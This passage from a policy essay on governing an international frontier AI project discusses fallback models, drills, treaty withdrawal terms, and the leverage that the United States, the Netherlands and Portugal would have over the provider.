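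*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers a cheaper starting point. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, and that funding could become the core of a joint project. Allies could also threaten to move chips, money and researchers from an American project to the joint one, a move that would slow the Americans in their competition with China. The paper notes that Washington might respond by threatening to withdraw military protection, which would frighten some allies more than losing access to a model.

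A fallback also needs customers, because software that nobody uses tends to decay. Brookings recommends that middle powers pool the capabilities that need scale and bind themselves to buy from one another. Abecassis and colleagues want them to build a shared alternative before they become more dependent.

Members that cannot afford to train their own models could ask the provider to deposit a copy of each of its models with a neutral custodian, who would release it to any member that the provider cut off without good reason. Nobody would have to train a second frontier model, so the arrangement could exist alongside a ban on outside training. However, the copies would go out of date, and each one would increase the risk of theft.

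Members would then have to practise using the fallback. A tax office could work on it for a week every year and record its errors, its backlog and anything that stopped working. A one-day drill, like Russia's regional disconnections, would miss weekly or monthly tasks. The provider could make drills difficult by refusing to export instructions and records, or by offering a discount to members that used nothing else. A treaty could prohibit both. Publishing the results would also help, since a provider that knew several members could manage without it would take their complaints more seriously.

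### Should leaving be expensive?

Some safety proposals make leaving difficult to deter members from withdrawing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a state withdraw only if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During a twelve-month notice period, the state would have to remove its large chip clusters under supervision. After it left, the other parties could act against it if it did dangerous AI work. The draft goes further than the withdrawal provisions its drafters readily found in other treaties.

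Helfer argues more generally that limits on exit can reassure both sides when one state pays another to stop doing harm. The payer fears that the other state will take the money and leave, while the state that has stopped fears that the payments will end. Many treaties also forbid withdrawal in the first few years and require notice afterwards, which gives the parties time to renegotiate.

When leaving is difficult, members may also have a reason to seek more say in decisions. Weiler argues that this happened in the European Community. As its law became harder to evade, governments took control of how it was made. The treaty provided for more majority voting from 1966. France objected and kept its ministers away from Community meetings for about seven months. The settlement, the Luxembourg Accord, in practice gave every member a veto. Governments also sent their own experts into each stage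 of drafting, and the Commission, which was supposed to lead the process, became more like a secretariat.

Weiler argues that governments could tolerate law they could not escape because they controlled what became law. The veto may also have made joining more attractive. A legal encyclopaedia he quotes calls it a significant factor in the decisions of Denmark, Britain and Greece to join. He does not claim that the court's rulings simply caused the French boycott, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, disliked supranational bodies anyway.

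France had a hold over the Community because the Community could not pass major laws without French ministers. An AI provider could keep answering requests while a member boycotted its meetings. To get something like France's hold, members would need rules requiring their fresh consent for important steps, such as the release of each new model. But Weiler reports that the veto made Community decisions slow and cumbersome, and a veto that could stop a dangerous release could also delay an urgent repair.

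Without such rules, if leaving were difficult, managers could have no reason to listen to members' complaints, as Hirschman warned. The difficulty would also bind members unequally, because the state that hosted the computers could still leave. The other members would have accepted a restriction that mainly strengthened the host.

Forethought suggests that belonging to a shared project removes states' incentives to develop frontier AI themselves. That makes dangerous models less likely to spread, but it also means that nobody is building an alternative that could discipline the project.

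Evidence from ordinary international organisations weakens the case for denying members a legal right to withdraw. Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make states more likely to leave, and that vetoes have helped keep dissatisfied states in. But few of those organisations handled anything as dangerous as a frontier model, so the finding may not hold for a safety treaty.

The dispute becomes easier to resolve if the treaty separates the safety rules from the service. A state could stop buying the provider's models and still have to obey the training limit and accept inspections. The treaty could then make the safety rules hard to leave while letting states leave the service easily. MacAskill's plan partly does this, since a state outside the project keeps some benefits as long as it obeys the limit.

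The separation works well for letter sorting, which an older model can do, but badly for defending a power grid if only a frontier model is good enough and the limit forbids anyone else from training one. The founders would then have to license a second developer, which could start the race they wanted to avoid, or rely on deposited copies. I think it is justified to make leaving the training limit difficult, but much harder to justify doing the same for the service, because trapping a member in the service makes nobody safer.

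### The United States, the Netherlands and Portugal

Under MacAskill's voting shares, the usefulness of these ways to discipline the provider would differ greatly among the member that dominates the project, a founder that supplies essential machines, and a small state that mainly uses the models.

| Lever | United States | Netherlands | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and appointments | Decides both alone | Needs American support | Needs American support |
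| Auditors and courts | Could refuse to enforce a ruling at home | Useful | Probably its best protection |
| Chips, power and sites | Hosts half of the computers | Strong but slow | None |
| Equal service | Hardly needs it | Useful | Essential |
| Replacing the operator | Can block it | Needs American support | Needs American support |
| Dated renegotiation | Usually gains from delay | Gains while its machines are essential | Gains only as part of a group |
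| Fallback | Already has one | Could help to build one | Open or deposited models |

The United States would be hard to discipline because it would lose so little by leaving. To change that, the other members would have to put more of the computers outside the country and control supplies it needed. But the United States would probably not join a project that gave others too much control, so the founders would have to find terms that constrained it but that it would still accept.

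The Netherlands has leverage because of ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the finest features on advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped exporting or servicing them, chip factories would eventually struggle to supply the provider with chips. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company. Leicht warns, about manufacturing generally, that the United States will rebuild capacity at home if its allies let theirs fall behind. The Netherlands would do best to ask for written rights while it is still hard to replace as a supplier.

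Portugal could not harm the provider by leaving, so it would need protections that did not depend on a threat to leave. Chatham House advises countries that align themselves with a superpower to practise "informed dependence". It recommends that they get written access guarantees and conditions for suspension where they can, and keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign AI systems and preserve other options. Portugal could also act through the European Union, which MacAskill would invite to join as a single member. A Portuguese complaint would carry more weight if it came from the EU.
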